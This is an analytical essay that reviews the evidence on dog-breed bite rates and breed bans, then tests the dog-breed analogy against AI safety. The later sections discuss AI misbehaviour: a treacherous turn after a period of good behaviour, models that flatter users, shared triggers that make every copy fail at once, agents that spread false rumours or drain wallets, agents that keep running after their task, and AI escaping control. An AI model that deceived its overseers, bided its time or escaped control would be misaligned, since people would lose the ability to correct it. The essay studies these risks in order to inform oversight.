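To calculate a breed's bite rate, we also need a reliable count of the dogs of that breed. Hasoon, Shipp and Hasoon (2020), in *A look at the incidence and risk factors for dog bites*, studied 6,683 reported bites in Harris County, Texas, and found pit bulls responsible for more of them than any other breed. "Pit bull" is a loose name for several related breeds and their mixes. These dogs are very common in America, so we would expect them to account for many bites even if they were no more likely to bite than other dogs.

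Britain's experience with the XL Bully, a large and muscular type of dog, shows how wrong a population estimate can be. According to a report by the Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises the British government, officials first estimated 10,000 dogs, but owners registered over 50,000. An attack rate based on the first number would have been at least five times too high.

### What breed reveals about temperament

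Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs and sequenced the DNA of 2,155 for *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*. Among purebred dogs, breed explained an average of about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour, ranging from 3 to 25 per cent depending on the trait. Predicting a dog's score from its breed's average instead of the average for all dogs therefore typically reduces the error by only about 5 per cent.

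Breed was more useful for predicting how readily a dog follows commands, but almost useless for predicting how easily a dog is provoked by something frightening or annoying. Genes mattered a good deal for most traits, but breed can still have a small effect because dogs of the same breed also differ genetically.

Morrill and colleagues acknowledge that the owners' answers may reflect stereotypes, since someone who expects a golden retriever to be friendly may see friendliness in it. The researchers therefore also studied mixed-breed dogs whose ancestry is hard to guess by looking, and ancestry again accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation.

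Hekman, in *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics*, warns that the result does not prove breed is meaningless. She writes that breed is a poor guide to one dog's behaviour, but that choosing certain breeds may improve someone's chances of getting a dog with a particular trait. For example, 40 per cent of golden retrievers scored in the top quarter for being comfortable with people, against 22 per cent of mixed-breed dogs, though most golden retrievers still scored below the top quarter.

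Breeds also contain distinct lines. *Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds* compared 716 Border Collies with 445 Labradors and found that show and working dogs of the same breed differed more in impulsivity than the two breeds did, although all the differences were small.

These surveys are good evidence about ordinary temperament, but they don't show how often different breeds carry out severe attacks. A small difference in averages can produce a large difference at the extremes. Suppose two equally common breeds differ in average aggressiveness by half a standard deviation, and a dog attacks severely only if it is four standard deviations above the calmer breed's average. If aggressiveness follows a normal distribution, breed would explain only 6 per cent of the variation in aggressiveness, but the more aggressive breed would have about seven times as many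 severe attackers. Nobody has shown that real breeds differ in this way, but the 9 per cent figure, which opponents of breed laws often quote, doesn't rule it out. A dog's temperament also doesn't show how much damage its bite would do.

### Telling what breed a dog is

A claim about a breed is useful only if people can tell which dogs belong to it. This is fairly easy for pedigree dogs. In Morrill and colleagues' sample, DNA tests confirmed the breed reported by the owner for almost 99 per cent of registered purebreds.

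Mixed-breed dogs are much harder to identify by breed. Gunter, Barber and Wynne (2018), in *A canine identity crisis*, tested the DNA of 919 dogs at two American shelters and found that fewer than 5 per cent were purebred. At one shelter, the main breed that staff had recorded from each dog's appearance matched the DNA for 57 per cent of 384 dogs. Staff did better with dogs that had more pit bull ancestry. But Gunter and colleagues also cite a study at a Florida shelter in which half of the dogs that assessors called pit bulls had no detectable ancestry from the breeds that label covers.

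DNA tests can disagree as well. *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared results from two companies that were sent samples from 21 dogs in Taiwan. The results often differed on whether a dog was an American Pit Bull Terrier or an American Staffordshire Terrier. This was a very small study of closely related breeds, so it gives little reason to doubt that a test can distinguish pit bulls from less similar breeds, such as poodles.

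Mistakes in identifying breeds can exaggerate or hide a breed's danger. If the police call any muscular dog that attacks someone a pit bull, but owners describe the same dogs to vets as boxer crosses, the attack rate for pit bulls will be too high. If people make the same mistakes with attackers and with harmless dogs, the attack rates for different breeds will look more alike than they are.

### Deaths and severe injuries

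Patronek and colleagues tried to find out what had happened before each of the 256 deaths, mostly by interviewing detectives and other investigators. In 87 per cent of cases nobody able to help was nearby, and in 85 per cent the victim knew the dog slightly or not at all. In 84 per cent the owner had not neutered the dog, and in 76 per cent the owner kept it away from family life, for instance on a chain. At least four of the seven factors they examined were present in 81 per cent of the deaths.

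The researchers could establish the breed to their own standard in only 45 cases, which involved 20 breeds. Press reports and animal control officers gave different breeds for 40 per cent of the dogs they both described. Much of this disagreement was between answers such as "Rottweiler" and "Rottweiler mix", and the figure falls to 12 per cent if naming one breed in common counts as agreement. Press reports could be compared in this looser way with pedigree, parentage or DNA records for 46 dogs, and they named at least one correct breed for every dog.

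Patronek and colleagues conclude that most of the deaths involved preventable factors and that breed was not one of them. The study can't show that breed makes no difference, because they didn't know the breed of most of the dogs and had no comparison group of dogs that hadn't killed anyone. Without that comparison group, it also can't show how much neutering or family life would help. The National Canine Research Council, where two of the five authors worked, paid for some of the research.

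The best-known evidence on the severity of bites comes from an American trauma centre and is cited in a review by The Journalist's Resource. Bini and colleagues recorded 228 patients with dog bites there over 15 years, and hospital records named the breed for 82 of them. The 29 patients bitten by pit bulls had a median injury score of 4, compared with 1 for the other 53. All three patients who died in this group of 82 had been bitten by pit bulls.

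The three deaths alone are weak evidence. If they had fallen at random among the 82 patients, all three would have been in the pit bull group about 4 per cent of the time. If one of the three dogs was really of another breed, the result would not be unusual, because chance would put at least two of the three deaths in the pit bull group about 27 per cent of the time. The difference in injury scores is harder to dismiss, but nobody knows the breed in the other 146 cases, and staff may have been more likely to record it after a terrible attack by a pit bull. Gunter and colleagues cite an Irish study that found no difference in bite severity between restricted breeds and others.

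A large, powerful dog probably does more damage than a small one when it attacks, and some evidence suggests that pit bulls cause worse injuries than other dogs. The evidence that they cause worse injuries than other dogs of the same size is much weaker.

### Britain's bans

The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 restricts types of dog that Parliament regarded as bred for fighting. It originally applied to the Pit Bull Terrier and the Japanese Tosa, and ministers soon added the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. The law classifies dogs by appearance rather than ancestry. For example, the BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* explains that a dog counts as an XL Bully if it reaches a minimum height and has enough of the type's other features.

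Since February 2024, people in England and Wales have needed an exemption to own an XL Bully, and must neuter it and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public. In *A year on since the XL Bully ban*, Middlemiss (2025), the chief veterinary officer, writes that the government banned the breed because deaths from dog attacks had risen and because of how many of the deaths involved XL Bullies.

The Act's earlier record was discouraging. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018) found that yearly deaths from dog attacks had continued to rise since 1991, and that hospital admissions for attacks had risen by 81 per cent since 2005. But a witness told a House of Commons committee that bites and deaths from the banned types had fallen. Both can be true, because a type of dog will bite fewer people if a law makes it scarce, but the public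 is safer only if the dogs people buy instead do less harm.

Recent figures don't show whether the XL Bully ban has worked. Elliott reports in *Britain's dog attack crisis* that police recorded 29,400 offences in 2025 in which an out-of-control dog injured someone, up from 16,040 in 2020. Countryfile's *Two years on* gives 31,398 offences for 2023 and 32,568 for 2024. Together, these figures would mean a 4 per cent rise in 2024 and a fall of about 10 per cent in 2025, but they come from separate requests to police forces and may not cover the same forces or offences.

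A single force's figures are easier to compare. Devon and Cornwall Police recorded 968 such offences in 2023, 1,219 in 2024 and 1,265 in 2025. Attacks there didn't fall after the ban, but they might have risen even more without it. One law firm blames the rise on dogs that people bought during the pandemic and never trained properly.

None of these totals is broken down by type of dog. The Metropolitan Police said that finding the breeds in its records would cost more than the limit for a freedom of information request. Totals are also a poor test of a breed ban. If a government banned breed B in the invented example and all its owners switched to A, severe attacks would fall from 11 a year to about 10.1. Chance alone moves a total that size up or down by about three, so the benefit would not be visible in the first few years.

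### Studies that compare places

Studies that compare places with and without a ban are more informative. One study in a review by The Journalist's Resource covers Manitoba, Canada, where 16 towns, cities and rural districts banned pit bulls. Hospital admissions for dog bites were 3.47 per 100,000 people a year where no ban applied and 2.84 where one did. Before Winnipeg introduced its ban, its rate was 29 per cent higher than that of Brandon, a city that never had one. Afterwards it was 10 per cent higher. Among people under 20, Winnipeg's rate went from 28 per cent higher than Brandon's to 8 per cent lower. This is some of the best evidence for a ban, although other changes in either city could also have affected the comparison.

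Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, compared places with and without breed laws, matched on population, housing and estimated dog ownership. They found no difference in the rate of emergency visits for dog bites. Both worked for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which opposes breed laws, but their design was better than a simple comparison of totals. The study might still have missed a fall in the rarest and worst attacks, because most emergency visits are for less serious bites. Gunter and colleagues also list studies from Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Italy in which bans failed to reduce bites.

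Italy later replaced its breed rules with a system that holds owners responsible and assesses individual dogs. *Fatal Dog Attacks in Italy (2009–2025)* found an average of 1.28 deaths a year from 1984 to 2009, under the old approach, and 3.18 a year afterwards. The number of registered dogs more than doubled over the past decade, which could account for much of the increase. The figures therefore don't show that the change caused more deaths, but they also don't support the idea that rules for owners are enough by themselves.

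### Regulating the breed or the owner

The case for regulating a breed depends on the harm being severe and on having no good way to tell which individual dogs are dangerous. A rule that waits for a dog to bite may come too late to prevent a child's death. Hekman says that behavioural assessments of dogs, even by experienced professionals, often prove invalid when researchers check them.

Even a very good test would fail many harmless dogs. If a test caught 90 per cent of the severe attackers in the invented example and wrongly failed 5 per cent of the other dogs, it would fail about 50,500 dogs a year to catch 10 attackers, or around 5,000 for each attacker caught. A ban on breed B would restrict 10,000 dogs to stop one attacker. The test would therefore be fairer and more effective than the ban, but no existing test is that accurate.

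Opponents reply that breed is an even worse way to identify dangerous dogs and diverts attention from what owners do. Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, thinks the law should concentrate on irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation (reported in Mansfield, 2026, *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*). The Dog Control Coalition says that any dog can be a risk if people breed it irresponsibly and socialise it poorly (quoted in Webb, 2026, *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny*).

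Bans also have drawbacks. Police expected to spend over £25 million on kennels and vets' bills in about the first year of the XL Bully ban, and The Independent's *Number of dog attacks rose after XL Bully ban* reports that owners gave up 848 dogs to be put down, without anyone assessing whether they were dangerous. Breeders can get round a definition based on appearance. Vet Times' *Puppies bought during COVID pandemic blamed for 'staggering' rise* (2026) mentions newspaper allegations that some were selling smaller dogs that were just as powerful but legal.

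Rules for owners also have gaps. Patronek and colleagues found evidence in only 38 per cent of the deaths they studied that the owner had let the dog become a danger to others, for example by ignoring earlier bites. An authority that acted only on such warnings would have missed many of the dogs that killed. In a smaller study of dogs that had bitten children, also in The Journalist's Resource's review, most owners had neutered their dogs and taken them to obedience classes. But among the dogs whose history was known, only 19 per cent had never bitten anyone before. An earlier bite therefore seems well worth acting on, whatever the breed.

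Lawmakers can require muzzles instead of banning a type of dog or leaving it unrestricted. A muzzle prevents bites without anyone having to predict which dog will attack, and it is a much smaller burden on the owner than losing the dog. The requirement makes sense for a type of dog if there is good evidence that its attacks are unusually severe. But British law requires exempted dogs to wear muzzles only in public, and 74 per cent of the American deaths happened on the owner's property. Supervising children around dogs of any breed might prevent some of these attacks.

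To say with confidence that one breed is safer than another, researchers would need to know how many dogs of each breed there are, how many people each breed injures and how badly, and whether owners keep them in similar conditions. Britain doesn't collect this information. The Animal Sentience Committee wants investigators to treat serious attacks more like deaths at an inquest, and notes that investigators often fail to take DNA even from dogs killed at the scene. A UK Parliament bill, the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (2026), would require ministers to publish a comparison of deaths from the previous three years before they ban another type. That would be an improvement, but three years would often include too few deaths to support a conclusion about a rare type, and the bill's summary doesn't mention counting the dogs.

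## What the dog-breed comparison shows about AI, and where it fails

Nobody can guarantee that no dog of a given breed will ever attack, yet millions of families keep dogs without worrying much about it. This could suggest that an AI system, like a breed, can be safer than another but never completely safe. It could also suggest that people don't need a guarantee for AI, since they manage well with dogs without one.

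Nobody seems to have published either version as a full argument. The closest is *When we put human ethics and value judgments into AI*, a question posted on the developer website GitHub by a user called lets-make-safe-ai. The user imagined a machine that understands people, serves them wholeheartedly and would sacrifice itself for them, then asked how it would differ from a dog, whether a dog is safe, and whether "a human level dog" would be, but didn't answer. Other writers have compared AI with dogs for narrower purposes, so any fuller version is a reconstruction.

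The first lesson is weak because the lack of guarantees for dogs shows little about what is possible for software. Engineers can design some programs so that their behaviour can be proved, but nobody designed a dog's brain that way. The second lesson depends on how closely AI failures resemble dog bites.

### Breeds, dogs and owners

| Dogs | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Breed | Model | Dogs of one breed have different genes, but copies of a model have the same parameters |
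| Individual dog | Deployed copy, with its instructions, tools and stored data | Copies differ only in what people add to them and what they meet in use |
| Owner | Company that deploys the model | A company may run a million copies and watch few of them closely |
| Breeding | Main training | Developers can repeat it in months |
| Obedience training | Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model's behaviour | A developer can do it once and copy the result |
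| Bite | Harmful act | A dog can bite only people within its reach |

The first row matters most. A dog's breed is a poor guide to its temperament, but two copies of a model with the same instructions and the same input will behave almost identically, apart from any randomness in word selection. So knowing which model a company uses is much more informative than knowing the breed of a neighbour's dog.

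The comparison is easiest to see in training. An article in Smithsonian Magazine describes teaching a dog to sit by rewarding it with praise and treats whenever it obeys. In reinforcement learning, developers similarly give an AI system positive feedback when it does what they want, and over many attempts it does so more often.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Fridman asked Yampolskiy why people should fear advanced AI more than the earlier technologies that had frightened them. Yampolskiy answered that a gun does nothing until a person uses it, but "a pit bull can decide to harm you". He was distinguishing tools from agents, and he added that an agent's decisions can be good or bad. He wasn't discussing whether any breed is safe. Fridman replied that companies were not building systems that made decisions without any human involvement. Fridman's reply became much less convincing after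 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

The pit bull remark supports the modest conclusion that people can't judge an agent only by its owner's intentions. Agency can also make a system safer. A gun fires for anyone who pulls the trigger, but a well-trained dog may refuse its owner's order to attack a child.

Silberzahn (2023), in *What a dog can teach you about the dangers of AI*, uses dogs to answer the worry that nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its results. He points out that people have used dogs for hunting and guarding for thousands of years without knowing how dogs reach their results. He is right that people can sensibly rely on something they don't understand. But they came to rely on dogs through very long experience of how dogs behave, and nobody has that experience with a new model.

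### Weinstock's Pomeranians and wolves

The most developed comparison between AI and dogs concerns who should pay when an AI agent does harm. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, described a framework he has developed with his colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. It rates agents on domesticity (how far someone controls the agent and can answer for it) and dangerousness (how much harm it can do).

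| Animal | Responsible owner | Danger | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Yes | Low | An Air Canada chatbot offered a discount that the airline refused to honour, and the customer sued |
| Pit bull | Yes | High | Armed forces use an AI system |
| Fox | No | Low | An agent spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | No | High | An agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

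Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock says people find it hard to accept that an AI agent could be like a wolf, because the law traditionally traces an agent's acts back to whoever it works for. He expects that thousands of layers of agents may come to instruct each other, until no court can connect the harm to a person. He also compares some agents to stray dogs, because someone set them up for a task and forgot about them, and they keep running after the task ends.

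His remedies follow from the comparison. A bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a collar that identifies its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He would also consider giving some AI systems a legal status like a corporation's, so that they could sue and be sued. He and his colleagues have been studying the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217 which required people who kept dogs in a royal forest to have three claws cut from one of each dog's forefeet, so that it couldn't chase the king's deer. The rule limited what a dog could do, so nobody had to judge its temperament, and refusing an agent access to money works the same way.

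The law on dogs needs some adjustment before it fits AI. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner was liable for a bite only if he had reason to know that the dog was dangerous, which often meant that it had bitten someone before. Many American states now make owners liable for the first bite. When one Labrador bites a postman, the owners of other Labradors learn almost nothing about their own dogs, but if one copy of a model empties a customer's account, every company that uses the model has reason to suspect its own copies. A court that applied the old rule to AI could reasonably treat the first harmful act by any copy as a warning about all of them, once the companies had heard of it.

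Weinstock's framework is useful for ordinary harms but limited in preventing very large ones. A company worth £1 million that might cause £1 billion of damage can lose only its £1 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Nobody could sue at all after a failure that killed everyone.

### What carries over

Someone who calls a breed safe has to say what harm they mean and in what setting. A sheepdog may be safe with adults on a farm but knock over toddlers in a flat. Similarly, the same model may be tolerably safe for summarising letters but unsafe with access to a bank account. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous.

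A good record does not exclude a rare attack. In O'Brien Communications Group's *Can Pit Bulls Be Trusted?*, a dog owner writes that he can trust his dog Eddie completely because he knows how he trained him. Suppose a dog like Eddie has lived with a family for ten years, or 3,650 days, without biting anyone. By the rule of three, his record alone shows only that his chance of biting is below about 1 in 1,200 a day, which still allows a bite about every three years. The family can be more confident than that because they also know about millions of other dogs. An article on HumanProgress says dogs still sometimes bite because breeders have overwritten their wolfish ancestry imperfectly.

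Severity matters as well as frequency. Suppose one model wrongly gives away 1,000 refunds of £50 a year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a power cut that costs £1 billion. The first model loses £50,000 a year and the second loses an average of £1 million, 20 times as much. But the second will probably go centuries without causing a power cut, while customers and journalists complain about the first.

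An article in Nautilus, a science magazine, goes further and argues that probabilistic confidence in AI is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. But it also says that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and software. If so, nobody could meet its demand for certainty, for AI or anything else. The article's other proposal, to put the burden of proof on companies, is much more practical.

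### A thousand dogs and a thousand copies

The strongest objection to treating a model like a breed is that its copies share their faults. Suppose that each of 1,000 dogs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone today, and that the dogs don't affect each other. There will be one attack a day on average. The chance that all 1,000 dogs attack on the same day is

(1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1/10³⁰⁰⁰

which is so small that people can ignore it.

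Now suppose that a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and that a certain trigger makes every copy do something harmful. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the trigger is present on any given day, the average is still one harmful act a day. But nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 1,000 copies fail.

| | 1,000 independent dogs | 1,000 copies with one shared trigger |
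|---|---|---|
| Average attacks per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no attacks in a day | 37 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Chance of more than ten attacks in a day | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 attack in a day | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of no attacks in 100 days | About 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ | 90 per cent |

A town hospital that can treat ten bite victims a day could cope with the dogs indefinitely. The copies injure no more people on average, but they would overwhelm the hospital about once every three years, which a comparison of average rates alone would miss.

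Shared faults also make a clean trial much less informative, because the copies do not fail independently. If all 1,000 copies went 100 days without a harmful act, the company might count 100,000 trials and put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000. But it has only 100 independent trials, so the bound should be 3 in 100. The true rate in this example is 1 in 1,000, about 33 times the bound the company would claim.

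Real copies fall between these extremes. They work for different people on different jobs, so most triggers will reach only a few of them at once, but a date, a change to a website they all use, or a published attack might reach every copy. Suppose that half of each copy's risk comes from a shared trigger and half from its own circumstances. There is still about one harmful act a day on average, but all the copies fail together about once in 2,000 days, or every five and a half years. Halving the shared part of the risk only halves how often they all fail together. A company could run several different models instead, but separately made systems can also fail from a common cause.

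One large advantage of identical copies is that people can repair them all together. Suppose a fault appears at different times in different copies, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per copy per day. Among 1,000 copies, it will typically appear within a day or two, and if someone notices, the developer can correct every copy. Retraining a dog after it bites does not improve other dogs, and a breeder has to wait for new puppies. Having identical copies therefore helps with faults that are frequent, visible and minor, but is very dangerous when a rare fault appears in every copy at once and does serious harm.

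### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

People who compare AI with an animal can choose one that suits their conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, once compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The young animal may be charming, but its mind is alien to its keeper, and when it grows up it could tear the keeper's face off.

A critic of such comparisons asked why Cotra had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid, and suspected that a friendly dog would have undermined her argument. The critic accepted that a young chimpanzee's good behaviour can mislead its keeper, but said this doesn't show that AI is likely to mislead people in the same way. The critic wanted people to argue from the details of how AI systems work, and was not claiming that AI resembles a golden retriever.

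Another participant replied that the golden retriever is the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. The critic answered that nobody seems to breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. Both points are reasonable, so the choice of animal can't settle how likely AI is to be dangerous.

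To get a probability from such comparisons, someone would have to collect every relevant case, whatever its outcome, and count how many turned out well. The result would depend heavily on what counts as relevant. The figure would be comforting for most dog breeds and alarming for most large wild animals. In *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Baldi and Segerie consider natural intelligence in general and conclude from human history that it isn't safe. Nobody has shown that AI belongs in one of these groups rather than another.

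Some of the critic's readers thought the critic was asking too much, since people can hardly think about an unfamiliar thing without comparing it to a familiar one. One suggested using an analogy to find a possibility worth investigating, then checking whether the two things are alike in that respect. The comparison with dog breeds is useful in this way because it prompts people to ask how much the copies of a model have in common, which they then have to answer using facts about models.

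### Selective breeding as a model of training

A more detailed argument compares training an AI to breeding dogs. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare it to natural selection. They argue that evolution selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception, so developers shouldn't expect an AI to want what they trained it for.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers have much more control than evolution did. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. Developers choose the examples and the behaviour they reward, much as breeders choose which dogs have puppies. The article calls dogs "somewhat reassuring". Compared with wolves, they have lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

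In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make a similar reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. These are the basic conditions for natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures, so he expected selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich answer that the result depends on who does the selecting. Farmers can breed cows for docility, and even fierce competition between farmers won't make the cows aggressive if buyers want calm ones.

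They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral and reproduced without human supervision, competition would favour the systems best at surviving and gaining power. They think this could gravely endanger human societies. Their argument therefore reassures only people who already expect developers to stay in control. It gives a good reason to think that market competition alone needn't produce hostile AI, but no reason to think that a hostile system couldn't escape.

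Breeding and training also share a weakness, because selection works only on what the selector can detect. The deer that tigers hunt can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing in the hunt selected against orange fur, even though it stands out to us in a green forest. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs produced pugs, which also have breathing problems that the breeders didn't want. Similarly, developers who reward answers that people like may get a model that flatters its users, and they may not notice if the people who rate the answers enjoy the flattery.

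Dogs are also easier to predict because breeders start with an animal they know well and change it gradually. A neural network can start from random numbers, and many different networks could pass the same tests. Training tends to find simple solutions, so complicated schemes that happen to pass the tests are less likely than a count of the possibilities suggests. But the simplest solution that fits the training data may still differ from what the developers intended.

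Training has some advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes and then choose among whole animals, whereas gradient descent can adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. A language model can also describe in detail what people want from a good assistant, while a dog's genes contain no concept of a good companion. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* acknowledges, however, that a model may understand what its developers want without acting on it, and that training on one narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere in strange ways.

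Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks breeding is a better comparison than natural selection and supports a much more tentative conclusion. If people were bred for friendliness and for accepting correction, he expects they would probably have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly people carefully continued the breeding, he thinks the process might break down only far beyond present human abilities. The comparison makes success with moderately capable systems more plausible, but the method could still fail for a superintelligence.

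### A dog that could outgrow its owner

Even excellent breeding might not make a far more intelligent dog safe. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes superintelligent dogs that still love having good owners. They might replace humanity with creatures that play with them more and care for them better, which an ordinary dog with the same wishes could not do.

People can live with the uncertainty about dogs partly because a dog's strength is limited. Puppies won't grow up to be vastly stronger or smarter than their parents, but a new AI model may be much more capable than the one before it.

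Evidence about dogs also lasts longer than evidence about AI models. Silberzahn dates the oldest identified dog to about 16,000 years ago, and next year's Labradors will be much like this year's. A study of Labradors is therefore still useful ten years later, but an AI developer will probably have replaced its model many times by then.

Yampolskiy adds that an intelligent system may change its behaviour when its position changes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that no test can rule out a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well for a time and then stops. An employee may find it sensible to follow orders while he has a boss, and act quite differently once he becomes the boss. A person raised in a religious family may also change their beliefs after reading new books. A dog may bite after years of good behaviour, for example because it is in pain, but it won't have spent those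 years waiting to gain power over its owner.

These examples show that a treacherous turn is possible but give little idea of how likely one is. Most employees who become managers don't betray their companies. But the possibility makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety, as evaluation awareness does, and this problem hardly arises with dogs.

### Tests that nobody could run on a dog

In other respects, models are much easier to study than dogs. Nobody can return a dog to the moment before it bit someone to test what would have prevented it. A developer who has saved a model's inputs and the state of its surroundings can rerun the same situation thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files after reading a certain email. If it does so in 400 of 10,000 reruns with the email and in 2 of 10,000 without it, the developer has very strong evidence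 that the email was a cause.

Developers can also test an AI system in dangerous situations without a real victim. They can give a copy of the system a simulated bank account, delete the copy afterwards and repeat the test with a new copy that has no memory of the first test. A dog remembers earlier tests, and leaving it alone with a baby to test it would endanger the baby.

Identifying a model can be far simpler too. A dog's breed is often hard to establish, but anyone with two model files can check whether they are identical. Customers who use a model over the internet usually can't do this, so they have to trust the company to tell them when it changes. The company can also withdraw every copy on its own servers within minutes, whereas Britain has spent years trying to restrict a few types of dog. But the company can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

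Researchers can record every calculation inside a model, which they could never do with a living brain. Yampolskiy doubts that this will give them a full understanding. He argues that a complete explanation of a large model would be too long for any person to absorb, and that a short one would leave things out, like an employer's list of the top ten reasons for firing someone. But researchers don't need a complete explanation to find a particular fault. If they can identify the internal activity that comes before a model deletes files without permission, they can watch for it in every copy. They would still have to check that this warning works when the model deletes files in an unfamiliar way.
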